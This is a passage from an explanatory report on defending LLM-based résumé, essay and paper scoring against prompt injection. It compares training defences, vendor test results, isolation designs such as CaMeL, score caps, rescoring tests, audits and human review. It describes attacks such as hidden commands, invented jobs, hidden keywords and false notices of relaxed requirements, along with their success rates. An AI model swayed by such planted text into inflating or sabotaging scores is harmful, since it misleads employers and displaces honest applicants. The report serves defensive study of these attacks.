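Published defences that stop known attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt to the defence, and *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports breaking trained defences of this kind. SecurityBrief UK describes a similar pattern in Google's tests of defences for Gemini, where basic defences worked well against simple attacks but less well against adaptive ones.

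Better training of this kind doesn't protect scoring from data injection. StruQ and SecAlign don't address it, because they count an attack as successful when the model obeys the injected instruction. A model that ignored every command in a résumé would still give the applicant credit for a hidden list of skills.

### What the defences cost honest applicants

Mu and colleagues developed a training method called Foreign Instruction Detection through Separation (FIDS). They took 10,000 examples of ordinary requests and inserted an unrelated instruction from another example between two sentences of the data. They then trained the model to point out the foreign instruction. Many of these instructions are harmless, such as a request to list the features of a smartphone, so the model can't rely on malicious wording and must notice that the instruction doesn't belong. The method doesn't require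 training data from hiring.

The table shows the percentage of attacks on résumé screening that succeeded with the warning, with FIDS and with both. The last row shows the percentage of unmanipulated candidates whom the model rated a potential or strong match.

| | No defence | Warning | FIDS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 30.6 | 18.8 | 16.0 | 9.1 |
| Invented job | 41.1 | 21.0 | 24.5 | 7.0 |
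| Keywords | 16.3 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 6.6 |
| Relaxed requirements | 80.9 | 80.7 | 54.6 | 41.1 |
| Average of the four | 42.2 | 32.1 | 26.8 | 16.0 |
| Honest candidates accepted | 46.2 | 33.7 | 35.9 | 26.8 |

The paper reports that the three defences cut the average attack success rate by 10.1, 15.4 and 26.3 percentage points, which means they prevented 24%, 36% and 62% of successful attacks. FIDS was least effective against hidden keywords, as expected of a method that looks for foreign instructions. It was especially effective against attacks at the end of the résumé, where it cut the success rate from 52.1% to 20.1%.

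With both defences, the model rejected about 42% of the honest candidates it had previously accepted. Suppose 1,000 people apply and ten of them manipulate their résumés. On these figures, the combined defences would stop two or three successful manipulations but also reject about 190 honest applicants whom the model would otherwise have accepted. Some of those 190 may have been poor matches anyway. An employer could also lower the threshold again, but the model uses only three labels, so it doesn't rank the candidates it has rejected.

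The same strictness may explain part of the apparent security. If the researchers compared attacked résumés with ratings given before they added the defence, a model that became harsher with every candidate would show a lower attack success rate even if it recognised no attacks. The results also seem to come from one small model, since 46.2% matches the share of candidates that Qwen3 8B accepted in the model comparison.

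The paper is unclear about what a FIDS model does after it detects an injection. It says in one place that the training answers also complete the original task, but the answer in its example only reports the foreign instruction and asks the user how to proceed. In that case, an employer would have a warning but no score, and would need a plan for handling that applicant.

### Resistance of current models

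AI companies now build this kind of training into their main models and publish test results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. OpenAI trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used its injections to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, which arrive in outside content, compared with 96.23% before. Astra's training continued the same approach, and OpenAI also tested it with GPT-Red, so the figure partly measures resistance to attacks like those used in its training.

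In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes an attack success rate of 2.0% when attackers had 15 attempts, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where the model operated a web browser.

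Three versions of GPT-5.6 appear in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's results, so the results can be compared. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures for indirect attacks, and the last column comes from Anthropic's card.

| Model | Success rate in OpenAI's tests (%) | Success within 15 attempts, Gray Swan benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|
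| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32 | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94 | 43.9 |

The two tests rank the models in opposite orders. Luna is the safest of the three against OpenAI's attacker and by far the most vulnerable on the other benchmark. Results also change with the setting. In Anthropic's February tests of Claude Opus 4.6, attacks never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

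Google DeepMind (2025) used a similar method for the older Gemini 2.5, training it on realistic injections to answer the user's original request instead of following the injected instructions. SecurityWeek reports that this helped, but one adaptive attack in an email scenario still succeeded 53.6% of the time, down from 99.8% with Gemini 2.0.

All of these tests concern agents. TechFeed reports that the Gray Swan benchmark covers coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. OpenAI's indirect attacks are meant to make an agent do something the user didn't request. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes attacks meant to steal private information from a conversation. None of the tests measures whether an attack can get an essay an extra mark or move a weak applicant up a list.

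The progress is still relevant to scoring, because a model that resists commands in an email probably also resists some commands in a résumé. But an organisation shouldn't use 0.21% or 2.0% as an estimate of its own risk. Attacks have succeeded even on agents. Dziemian (2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. The competition took place before Opus 5 and Astra were released.

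### Workflow designs that stop harmful actions

Another approach is to assume that the model may be fooled and limit the consequences. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The last column of the table applies each design to scoring.

| Design | How it works | What a document can still change |
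|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, but the model can't assess a document it never reads |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside text | The content of those actions, such as the score it records |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and a further step combines the answers | The answer about that document |
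| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing the document, and a second reads it without any tools | The value that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, which then runs on the outside text | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes text from the prompt once the model no longer needs it | Whatever the model took from the text earlier |

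CaMeL (2025) is the best-known implementation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) classes it as a dual LLM design, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use it as their example of code-then-execute. One model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any outside text, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the documents. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the system labels each piece of data with its origin and checks every use of a tool against a policy. For example, a policy could stop the system from sending information from one applicant's file to another applicant.

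*Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL is much more secure than marking and warnings on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tests, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness.

None of these designs fully protects scoring from injection. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, an assistant plans to read a calendar and email the day's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can't add a new action or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the email. Similarly, an applicant can manipulate a score without adding an action, because the planned action is to record a number that depends on the applicant's text.

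No design can cut that link completely. If a résumé had no influence on its own score, then

f(J, R) = f(J, R′) for every pair of résumés R and R′,

and every applicant for the job would get the same score. An agent can do its work without taking orders from a web page, but a scorer can't do its work without taking information from the résumé.

CaMeL's labels are still useful when a decision draws on several sources. For example, a program could use them to reject an exam grade that comes from the applicant's essay instead of the school's transcript.

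### Scoring extracted facts by a fixed rule

An organisation can go further if it stops asking the model for a judgement. The fixed fields in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' résumé assistant are a start, and they also suggest letting users check answers against quoted evidence. Combining these ideas gives a workflow for an IT support job like this:

1. The employer writes a form with narrow fields and a rule for each. Five or more years of relevant work earns two points, two to four years earns one, and less earns none.
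2. A model without tools reads one résumé. For each field, it returns a value and copies the passage that supports it, for example a line that lists a technician's job from 2018 to 2024.
3. A program checks that the copied passage appears word for word in the visible text. It also calculates the number of years from the dates, so the model doesn't have to.
4. A second model or a person checks whether the passage really supports the value.
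5. A program applies the rule, adds up the points and ranks the applicants.
6. Before the final decision, the employer confirms the facts that matter most with a university or a former employer.

Each step removes some of the applicant's influence. A false notice about relaxed requirements would no longer work, because the model that reads the document doesn't apply the requirements. There would be no field for the sentence of praise that helped candidates in Baxi and colleagues' experiment. A command could still make the model report ten years of experience, but the model would have to copy a supporting passage, and the third step would reject any passage that wasn't in the document. The same check would have caught the Python skills that a model invented for the supermarket cashier in Wirth's study.

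Employers can protect the recruiter's summary in a similar way. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose having a model write a template with blanks, such as "has _ years more experience than the next candidate", without seeing the résumés. A program then fills in the blanks with values extracted from the résumés. An applicant could still corrupt a number but could no longer supply the summary's argument, the way the hidden text did for the cashier.

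This reasoning is persuasive, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyse designs and don't measure how often attacks on those designs succeed. A visible lie, such as a false job, still passes the first five steps because the model correctly copies what is on the page. The model might also copy a real passage that doesn't support its answer, such as a line about a manager's experience, and the second model could miss this or be misled by the passage itself. If the model overlooks a qualification, there is no passage to check, so the applicant loses points without anyone noticing.

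The larger drawback is that many criteria don't fit on a form. A program can count years of work, but it can't assess whether an essay's argument is original or a research paper's method is sound. These criteria require judgement, and if a model makes that judgement, the text can sway it. Using a form suits licences, grades, dates, test results and some medical information. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of a diagnosis chatbot, the summary is a structured list of symptoms with no room for a command, although a patient can still name a false symptom.

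A rigid rule can be unfair too. With a cutoff at 60 months of experience, applicants with 59 and 60 months get different scores, and a career in an unusual order may not fit the form. But the employer can see and change such a rule more easily than a model's overall assessment.

### Capping what each part can add

When a model has to judge quality, the organisation can limit how many points any one judgement is worth. Suppose a university scores applicants on five criteria worth two points each and admits those with at least seven of the ten points. Each criterion has its own part of the application, and a separate model call reads only that part. A program keeps each score between 0 and 2 and adds up the five scores.

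Let sᵢ be the honest score for part i, and let A be the set of parts that an attacker can write to. The attacker can then gain at most

Σ (2 − sᵢ), summed over the parts in A,

which is never more than two points per part. Text confined to one part can therefore add at most two points of ten, however completely it fools the model. An applicant with an honest total of 4 could reach 6 and would still be rejected. If one model had read the whole application and given a single score, the same text might have raised it to 10.

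The bound depends on scoring the five parts separately. If one model reads all five and returns five scores in one reply, text in the first part can change every score. The bound also protects only against attackers far enough below the cut-off. An applicant who would honestly score 5 or 6 may need only one successful manipulation to reach it.

The bound fails when the same person writes every part. A is then the whole application, and an applicant with a total of 4 can gain the missing six points by putting similar text in all five parts. Applicants write every part of most résumés, so splitting a résumé into sections for education, skills and experience doesn't cap what they can gain.

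Splitting can even help the attacker. Take an applicant who has one point on each criterion and needs two more. Suppose the text works half the time in each part, independently, and adds one point when it does. The chance that it works in at least two of the five parts is

1 − 0.5⁵ − 5 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 81%.

With one model call for the whole application, the same text would work 50% of the time. If it worked only 10% of the time, splitting the application across five calls would lower the chance of success slightly, to about 8%. In practice, the trick would probably tend to work on several calls or none, because the same model would read it all five times, and the two designs would then differ less.

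The cap protects much better when different people write the parts. In the next table, the applicant writes two parts, the school sends the grades directly, and two referees write to the university themselves.

| Part | Writer | Honest score | Highest score the applicant can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | Applicant | 1 | 2 |
| List of activities | Applicant | 1 | 2 |
| Grades | School | 1 | 1 |
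| First reference | Teacher | 1 | 1 |
| Second reference | Employer | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 6 |

The applicant now stays below the cut-off even if every attempt succeeds. This depends on how many parts each person can write to, which the university can look up in its exposure inventory. If the applicant gave a false email address for the employer and wrote the employer's letter too, the highest possible total would rise to 8. If one consultant drafted the essay and both references, those parts would count as having one writer.

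References are never fully independent, because applicants choose people who like them. A generous teacher may exaggerate even when the letter contains no hidden command. The same two-point cap limits the effect of exaggeration, but it also limits how much a truthful letter can help an exceptional student. Giving outside evidence more weight makes the score harder to manipulate but disadvantages applicants who don't know anyone suitable to write for them.

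When several people assess the same quality, the university can further limit each writer's influence by how it combines their letters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend steps that are robust to tampering with individual inputs, and the median is one simple example. Suppose three references receive scores of 0, 1 and 1. If the first referee's text causes the model to give a 2 instead, the average rises from 0.67 to 1.33, but the median stays at 1. With three letters, one manipulated score cannot move the median outside the range of the other two, but an applicant who secretly writes two of the letters controls the median.

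## Detecting manipulated decisions from the results

Checks on a document's text can miss a new manipulation. In *SafeReview* (2026), the detector PromptGuard missed at least 88% of manipulated papers at each of three thresholds. But a successful manipulation has to raise a document's score above what it would have been otherwise. An organisation can look for that difference even if it doesn't recognise the text that caused it.

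### Scoring a document again

The invariance tests used to check a workflow can also check a single document. If the document's score drops sharply after a change that shouldn't matter, the score probably depended on something other than the applicant's qualifications.

| Change | What a large fall suggests | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the visible text | Hidden text raised the score | Visible commands and false claims |
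| Remove one part | That part raised the score | Text repeated in several parts |
| Paraphrase the document | The score depended on exact wording | Text that works through its meaning |
| Put the parts in another order | The score depended on position | Text that works anywhere |

Zhang and colleagues' visual detector already produces the two versions needed for the first test. Scoring both would show whether the hidden text changed the result. A watermark fragment should not affect the score, while a hidden list of skills might raise it by two points.

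Removing parts of an input can show which text caused a decision. One method tested in *TracLLM* (2025) splits a document into 100-word passages, removes each in turn, and measures how much less likely the model's original output becomes. A 500-word résumé would need five extra runs, and a 10,000-word paper would need 100. *AttnTrace* (2025) instead uses the model's attention weights, which customers of a commercial model usually can't see. Removing a real job from a résumé also lowers its score, so someone still has to read the passage and decide whether it deserved the points.

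Paraphrasing should work best against computer-optimised strings of characters, which stop working when the characters change. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a related defence, which makes small random changes to several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. The attacks were jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules) that worked through their meaning. They succeeded 15.17% of the time with the defence and 13.33% without it. A false notice about relaxed job requirements could similarly survive a paraphrase. The applicant's text could also manipulate the model that paraphrases it.

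Whether a change is harmless depends on the criterion. For example, adding relevant detail to a text should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage (*SANE*, 2026). A paraphrase can also change the meaning by accident, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which reports about 560,000 similar tests on three LLMs.

Honest résumés can fail these tests even when the facts stay the same. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each résumé in five styles. A program checked that every version kept the same evidence. When the style changed, small open models reversed or otherwise changed their ranking of two candidates in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons. A fifth of the pairs were equally qualified by design, so a tiny change in score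 could reverse their ranking, but these pairs alone can't account for such high rates. For one model, simulated errors in text extraction changed 47% of the rankings and AI-polished prose changed 40%.

### Setting a threshold

Scores also vary when nothing has changed, so an invariance test needs a threshold. An organisation can set one in four steps:

1. Score several hundred trusted documents repeatedly without changing them, and calculate σ, the standard deviation of a document's scores around its own average.
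2. Make the harmless change to the same documents and measure how far it moves their scores.
3. Decide how many false alarms are acceptable, and set the threshold accordingly.
4. Check the false-alarm rate on a fresh set of trusted documents.

Suppose σ is 0.4 on a ten-point scale and the harmless change has no effect of its own. If the organisation scores each version n times and compares the averages, the difference has a standard deviation of

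σ√(2/n).

The standard deviation of the difference is 0.57 for two single scores and 0.25 for two averages of five. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the scores of about 0.135% of honest documents will fall by more than three standard deviations. The last three columns of the table show the share of manipulated documents the test would catch, depending on how many points the manipulation adds.

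| Scores per version | Threshold | False alarms in 10,000 honest documents | Adds 0.5 | Adds 1 | Adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 13.5 | 2% | 11% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.76 | 13.5 | 15% | 83% | nearly 100% |

Averaging lets the test catch much smaller manipulations. The number of false alarms stays the same because the threshold shrinks along with the standard deviation. If 100 of 10,000 documents contain text that adds one point, the test would flag 11 of them using single scores and 83 using averages of five. Either way, it would also flag about 13 honest documents. A test that also flags large rises, to look for sabotage, would produce 27 false alarms. Using all four tests on every document could produce up to four times as many.

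Scoring a document ten times costs money, but a search for successful upward manipulation needs to cover only the few documents that advanced. The visible-text test costs even less, because the two versions differ only if the file contains hidden text. Zhang and colleagues' rules flagged suspicious text in about 2% of résumés. Testing only those 200 out of 10,000 would produce less than one false alarm on average.

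The organisation has to measure σ on its own system. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models scored pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 on a ten-point scale. If an organisation wanted a threshold of three standard deviations but assumed σ was 0.4 when it was 0.6, its threshold would be only two standard deviations, and it would get about 230 false alarms per 10,000 documents instead of 13 or 14.

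Setting the temperature to zero, which tells the model to always choose its most likely next word, reduces this variation but may not remove it. Yagubyan also had the models choose the better of two answers. With GPT-4o mini, the share of choices that differed from the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8%, but with GPT-4.1 mini it fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four Gemini and Claude models at temperature zero. Their instability ranged from 0.13% for a Haiku model to between 5% and 10% for Sonnet 4.5, and reached about 40% on close calls, which are common near a cut-off.

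Repeated scoring can't correct a model's bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that models scored essays consistently but wrongly, each in its own direction. Such bias matters less in an invariance test, because a model that scores both versions half a point too low still gives the right difference between them.

A harmless change that itself moves scores is more serious. If τ is the standard deviation of that movement among honest documents, the difference has a standard deviation of

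√(2σ²/n + τ²).

With σ = 0.4, five scores per version and τ = 0.5, this is 0.56, so the correct threshold is about 1.7. Keeping the threshold at 0.76 would produce nearly 900 false alarms per 10,000 documents. Scoring each version more times reduces only the first term. Chen and Xiao's results suggest that τ could be large for paraphrases and layout changes, which makes the visible-text test the most dependable of the four.

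*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning the model that judges a chatbot benchmark, without changes, moved the overall score by about one point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of invariance tests and similar methods, warns that many studies run each test only once or a few times, which is too few to separate defects from chance. The normal distribution is also only an approximation, especially when a model gives whole-number scores. The fourth step is therefore necessary, and confirming a false-alarm rate near 0.1% takes a few thousand documents.

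### Scoring against the wrong answer

Another test changes the criteria but keeps the document the same. An honest answer that is right under the real answer key should be wrong under a false one. If the model accepts an answer under both keys, something other than the answer is determining the result.

In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025) tested this on 600 questions. For each question, they prepared a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack that reworded the question instead of answering it. The table includes the F1 score, which is high only when both precision and recall are high.

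| Model | Attacks accepted with the real key only (%) | F1 for detecting attacks with both keys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.8 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 95.8 | 0.96 |
| o1 | 99.8 | 1.00 |

The combined test had little effect on the acceptance of correct answers. GPT-4o mini accepted 95.2% of them, compared with 97.7% before, and o1 accepted 98.5% both times. But a third of the submissions were attacks, and flags would be less reliable if attacks were rarer. GPT-4o mini's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the submissions that weren't attacks, so if only 1% of submissions were attacks, roughly 44% of those it flagged would be real attacks.

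The prompts also make the results hard to generalise. The prompt with the real key included an instruction to accept input that "aligns with the question", which a reworded question arguably does. The prompt with the false key included an explicit instruction to accept a rephrased question. This second prompt therefore helped the model recognise the only attack in the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would detect an unknown attack. Liu and colleagues didn't report results for direct commands because they had found that recent models mostly resisted them.

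The idea still suggests a useful test for hiring, which is to score an IT technician's résumé against a nursing job. An honest résumé should score badly, while one containing a command to give high marks might still score well if the command works. The test would miss hidden keywords copied from the IT advertisement, because they wouldn't raise the score for a nursing job. *MELON* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents. It runs the agent again with a neutral task in place of the user's, and treats an action that appears in both runs as a sign of an attack.

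### Disagreement between models

A second model can expose a manipulation that works only on the first. The organisation first has to allow for ordinary disagreement, since one model may be harsher than the other. Let d be the first model's score minus the second's, m the average of d over all documents, and s its standard deviation. A document is suspicious if

(d − m) / s > 3.

This test is often weak because models disagree so much about documents that have not been manipulated. In Mu and colleagues' study, three models gave the same label to only a fifth of candidates. Yagubyan compared two OpenAI models and found that they usually preferred the same answer on only 22 of 29 tasks. If s is 1.2 points, a gap counts as suspicious only if it is 3.6 points larger than usual, so a manipulation that adds three points would normally go unnoticed.

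An organisation can also combine the scores of several models. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested committees that took a majority vote or the median score. Attacks succeeded 25% to 74% of the time against single models, depending on the model and method. They succeeded 15% to 27% of the time against a mixed committee of five models, and 10% to 19% of the time against seven models.

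The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The simplest attack succeeded against the paper's five models between 30% and 67% of the time. If those models had made up the committee and failed independently, a majority would have failed about 49% of the time, far more than the 18.7% reported. The same calculation gives about 15% if it uses the lower rates at which the attack changed a model's verdict. The committee figures may therefore count only changed verdicts, a stricter measure of the attack's success. The paper also doesn't identify the seven models in its largest committee, since it names only five. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which repeats figures from the same experiments, reasonably argues that filters look for commands, so detecting manipulation without commands requires comparing several models' verdicts.

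No comparison between models can find a manipulation that works on all of them. When Maloyan and Namiot took simple commands that worked on one open model and tried them on another, 62.6% worked again. A check against a second open model would have missed those. Between the two proprietary models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the figure was 25.2%. Both models are old, and other studies found attacks that work more widely:

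- In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), the same attack was the most effective one against all four judges, with a reported success rate of 94.55%.
- *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) found that altered images tuned on a small open model also fooled GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Models also make some of the same ordinary errors, especially the more accurate models. When Kim and colleagues compared 20 LLMs' ratings of résumés with their own ratings, the models' errors had an average correlation of about 0.65. *Monocultural Biases* found that post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as intended, increased agreement on hiring decisions across ten model families. An employer that picks the two most accurate models may therefore get two that are wrong about the same people. All the models may also be misled by the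 same lie in a résumé's visible text.

Another option is to ask one model for a different type of judgement. A survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reports that absolute scores are much easier to manipulate than comparisons between two texts. A résumé that scores 9 but loses most direct comparisons with résumés that scored 7 deserves a closer look. But comparisons can also be manipulated. Baxi and colleagues moved weak candidates to the top of DeepSeek's rankings with a single sentence.

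### Comparing scores with independent evidence

Evidence is more useful if the applicant can't alter it and the model hasn't read it. For programming assignments, teachers can use unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and check the results. The messages to the grader that Sahoo and colleagues put in student code don't affect these tests.

A low test result doesn't prove that a high grade is wrong. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) notes that automatic tests usually give no partial credit, so a good program with one typing error may fail everything. A teacher can allow for this by comparing the grades of students with similar test results. Suppose students who pass two of ten tests normally get grades around 35 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 12. A grade of 50 would be unremarkable, but a 90 is more than four standard deviations above the average, so the teacher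 should read that program.

For a résumé, the evidence could be a short interview in which everyone gets the same questions. The interviewer shouldn't know the model's score, which might influence their judgement. Suppose 20% of honest candidates who advance do badly in the interview, for example because they are nervous, compared with 70% of those who advanced through manipulation. Among 50 interviewees, ten of them manipulators, about seven manipulators and eight honest candidates would do badly, so a bad interview raises the probability of manipulation from 20% to 47%. If only 1% of interviewees had manipulated their résumés, a bad interview would raise the probability to just over 3%, because nearly everyone who did badly would be honest.

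Checking credentials against official records gives clearer results. If the model awarded points for a nursing licence that isn't in the official register, the score is wrong however the claim got into the file. This check also finds the visible lies that invariance tests and model comparisons miss. But it covers only facts that someone else records, so an employer can't use it to find out whether the model overrated a candidate's leadership.

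### Monitoring the distribution of scores

An organisation can also look for unusual patterns across all its scores. Suppose that, without manipulation, the scores of 10,000 documents would be normally distributed with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.2. If 1% of the documents contain text that adds three points, the average rises by only 0.03, which a slightly stronger group of applicants could also cause. The top of the distribution changes much more, as the table shows (ignoring the upper limit of ten for simplicity).

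| | No manipulation | 1% manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 6.00 | 6.03 |
| Scores above 8 | 478 | 553 |
| Scores above 9 | 62 | 111 |

Random variation would normally change the number of scores above 9 by about eight, so an increase of 49 would be easy to notice. Nearly half the documents scoring above 9 would be manipulated. The increase would be harder to detect if manipulators asked for an 8 instead of a 10. A cluster of scores just above a secret cut-off would suggest that an insider had leaked the cut-off.

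Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Beyond Imitation* added manipulative text to papers and measured how much several review systems' scores changed. The researchers' own system had the smallest average change, but the standard deviation of its changes was 2.46 or 1.85 points, depending on who gave the score, so some papers' scores moved a long way. The system detected the text in only eight of 50 cases.

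Monitoring the model's written explanations may reveal even less. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the hidden command to be positive raised scores, but the reviews discussed almost exactly the same topics as before. An employer also doesn't know what a manipulated explanation will contain, unlike conferences that plant hidden phrases and so know what to search for in a review.

An unusual number of top scores can have innocent causes, such as higher pay attracting stronger applicants or an update to the model. To rule out an update, the organisation can rescore the same 200 old documents every week. If their scores rise too, the model has changed. If only new documents score higher, the applicants or what they submit have changed, and someone should read a sample of the top-scoring documents.

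### Choosing documents to audit

An audit is a thorough check of a document and its score, whether or not anything looks suspicious. The calculation that limited how many cases the hireEZ detectors could have missed also shows how large an audit must be. If a share q of documents is manipulated, a random sample of n has a 95% chance of including at least one when

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q).

This gives 299 documents if the rate is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. The formula applies only if the auditor recognises every manipulated document. If the auditor recognises only 70% of them, the figure for a 1% rate rises to 427.

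A sample of 299 decisions can show that manipulation exists but can't measure its rate precisely. If 1% of decisions were manipulated, the sample would contain three cases on average, but finding three cases is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

Auditing the people who advanced is a faster way to find upward manipulation, because successful manipulators end up in that group. The share of manipulated documents among them is

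b × P(advance | manipulated) / P(advance),

where b is the base rate. Suppose 500 of 10,000 applicants advance, and 40 of the 100 who manipulated their documents are among them. The share is then 0.01 × 0.40 / 0.05 = 8%, eight times the base rate. Suppose also that rivals have sabotaged another 20 documents, and the model rejected all of these.

| Group audited | Documents | Raised by manipulation | Sample to find one raised document | Sabotaged | Sample to find one sabotaged document |
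|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 100 | 299 | 20 | 1,497 |
| Advanced | 500 | 40 | 36 | 0 | impossible |
| Rejected | 9,500 | 60 | 473 | 20 | 1,422 |

An organisation that audits only successful applicants could check all 500 and never find a victim of sabotage. Auditing rejected applicants takes less work if the organisation starts with those whose independent evidence is strong. If 1,000 of the rejected applicants have excellent verified grades and 15 of the 20 victims are among them, a sample of 199 from this group has a 95% chance of including a victim. A smaller random sample of the other rejected applicants is still necessary because the remaining five victims have no such evidence. This second sample would also find qualified people whom the model rejected through ordinary error.

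The organisation should report targeted and random audits separately, because the choice of sample can change the result a lot. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) checked an automatic system that labels false claims in chatbots' answers. For one type of question, the system's precision was 67% on a sample of hard cases and 96% on a representative one. The checkers were LLMs, so neither figure is exact, but the gap is large.

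Mixing the samples also distorts the estimated rate. Suppose auditors check 100 people who advanced and find eight manipulated documents, then check 400 who were rejected and find two. Ten out of 500 suggests a rate of 2%. But those who advanced make up only 5% of applicants, so the correct estimate is

0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 0.5% ≈ 0.9%.

Choosing items for human checking at random protects the estimate even when the model is badly wrong. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that combines LLM judgements of every item with human checks of a random portion, between 5% and 15% in its tests. The estimates remained valid when the researchers biased the LLM judges or raised the correlation between the judges' errors from 0.16 to 0.82. Worse judges only increased the number of human checks needed. An organisation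 using the method can also look at the results as they arrive and stop once the estimate is precise enough, which would make an ordinary confidence interval unreliable.

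## Human review, flagged people and legal duties

Many organisations rely on a person to catch what their software misses. The law firm Mintz, in *AI Prompt Injections*, calls meaningful human review "the single most important safeguard" for employers. Review works as a safeguard only if reviewers notice the model's errors and overrule it. The best hiring experiment suggests that people mostly go along with the model, although it didn't test manipulated files.

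### How far people follow a model's advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. The fifth candidate's résumé was written for a different job.

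Participants made their first choice without advice, then saw simulated AI recommendations in the next three rounds. Some recommendations were balanced, some moderately favoured one group at rates based on tests of real models, and the most extreme included candidates from only one group. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates.

| Recommendations | High-paid jobs (%) | Low-paid jobs (%) |
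|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 41 |
| Balanced | 49 | 54 |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75 | 70 |
| White candidates only | 90 | 85 |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25 | 23 |
| Other group only | 9 | 14 |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants followed them almost exactly. For high-paid jobs, the recommendations favoured White candidates 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.

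Distrusting the advice did little to protect people from its influence. Among participants who rated the recommendations as poor, advice to choose only non-White candidates for a high-paid job still lowered the probability of favouring White candidates by about 45 percentage points. Hiring experience made no clear difference either.

The experiment has an important limit as evidence about manipulation, because the four qualified candidates were equal by design. Participants lost nothing by following the advice, and using it to break a tie is fairly reasonable. For a manipulation to succeed, the reviewer has to accept a worse candidate. The simulated system never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show how many participants would have followed such a recommendation.

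But the discarded data aren't reassuring. Participants chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of the original 2,300 rounds (15%) without any recommendation to do so. Wilson and colleagues excluded these choices as lapses of attention. Real recruiters may be more careful than online participants, but the researchers set the time limit to match the pace of real résumé screening.

Other research offers no simple remedy. In the studies that Wilson and colleagues review, explanations sometimes made people less likely to follow bad advice and sometimes didn't, and people relied on bad advice less when the task was easy. A reviewer who reads the CV can easily see that a cashier has no experience in data science, but one who reads only the model's explanation may see an argument that the hidden text produced, as in Wirth's experiment.

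A simple model shows how much depends on the reviewer's independence. Suppose a manipulation fools the model with probability m. The reviewer then accepts the model's verdict without really judging the file with probability w, and otherwise makes the same mistake unaided with probability e. The manipulation gets past both with probability

m[w + (1 − w)e].

If m is 50% and e is 20%, a reviewer who defers 90% of the time lowers the manipulator's chance of success from 50% to 46%, while one who defers 20% of the time lowers it to 18%.

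Even an excellent reviewer protects only the people whose files someone opens. In the university admissions example, that excludes any applicant whom a manipulator displaced from the top 1,500.

### What a reviewer needs

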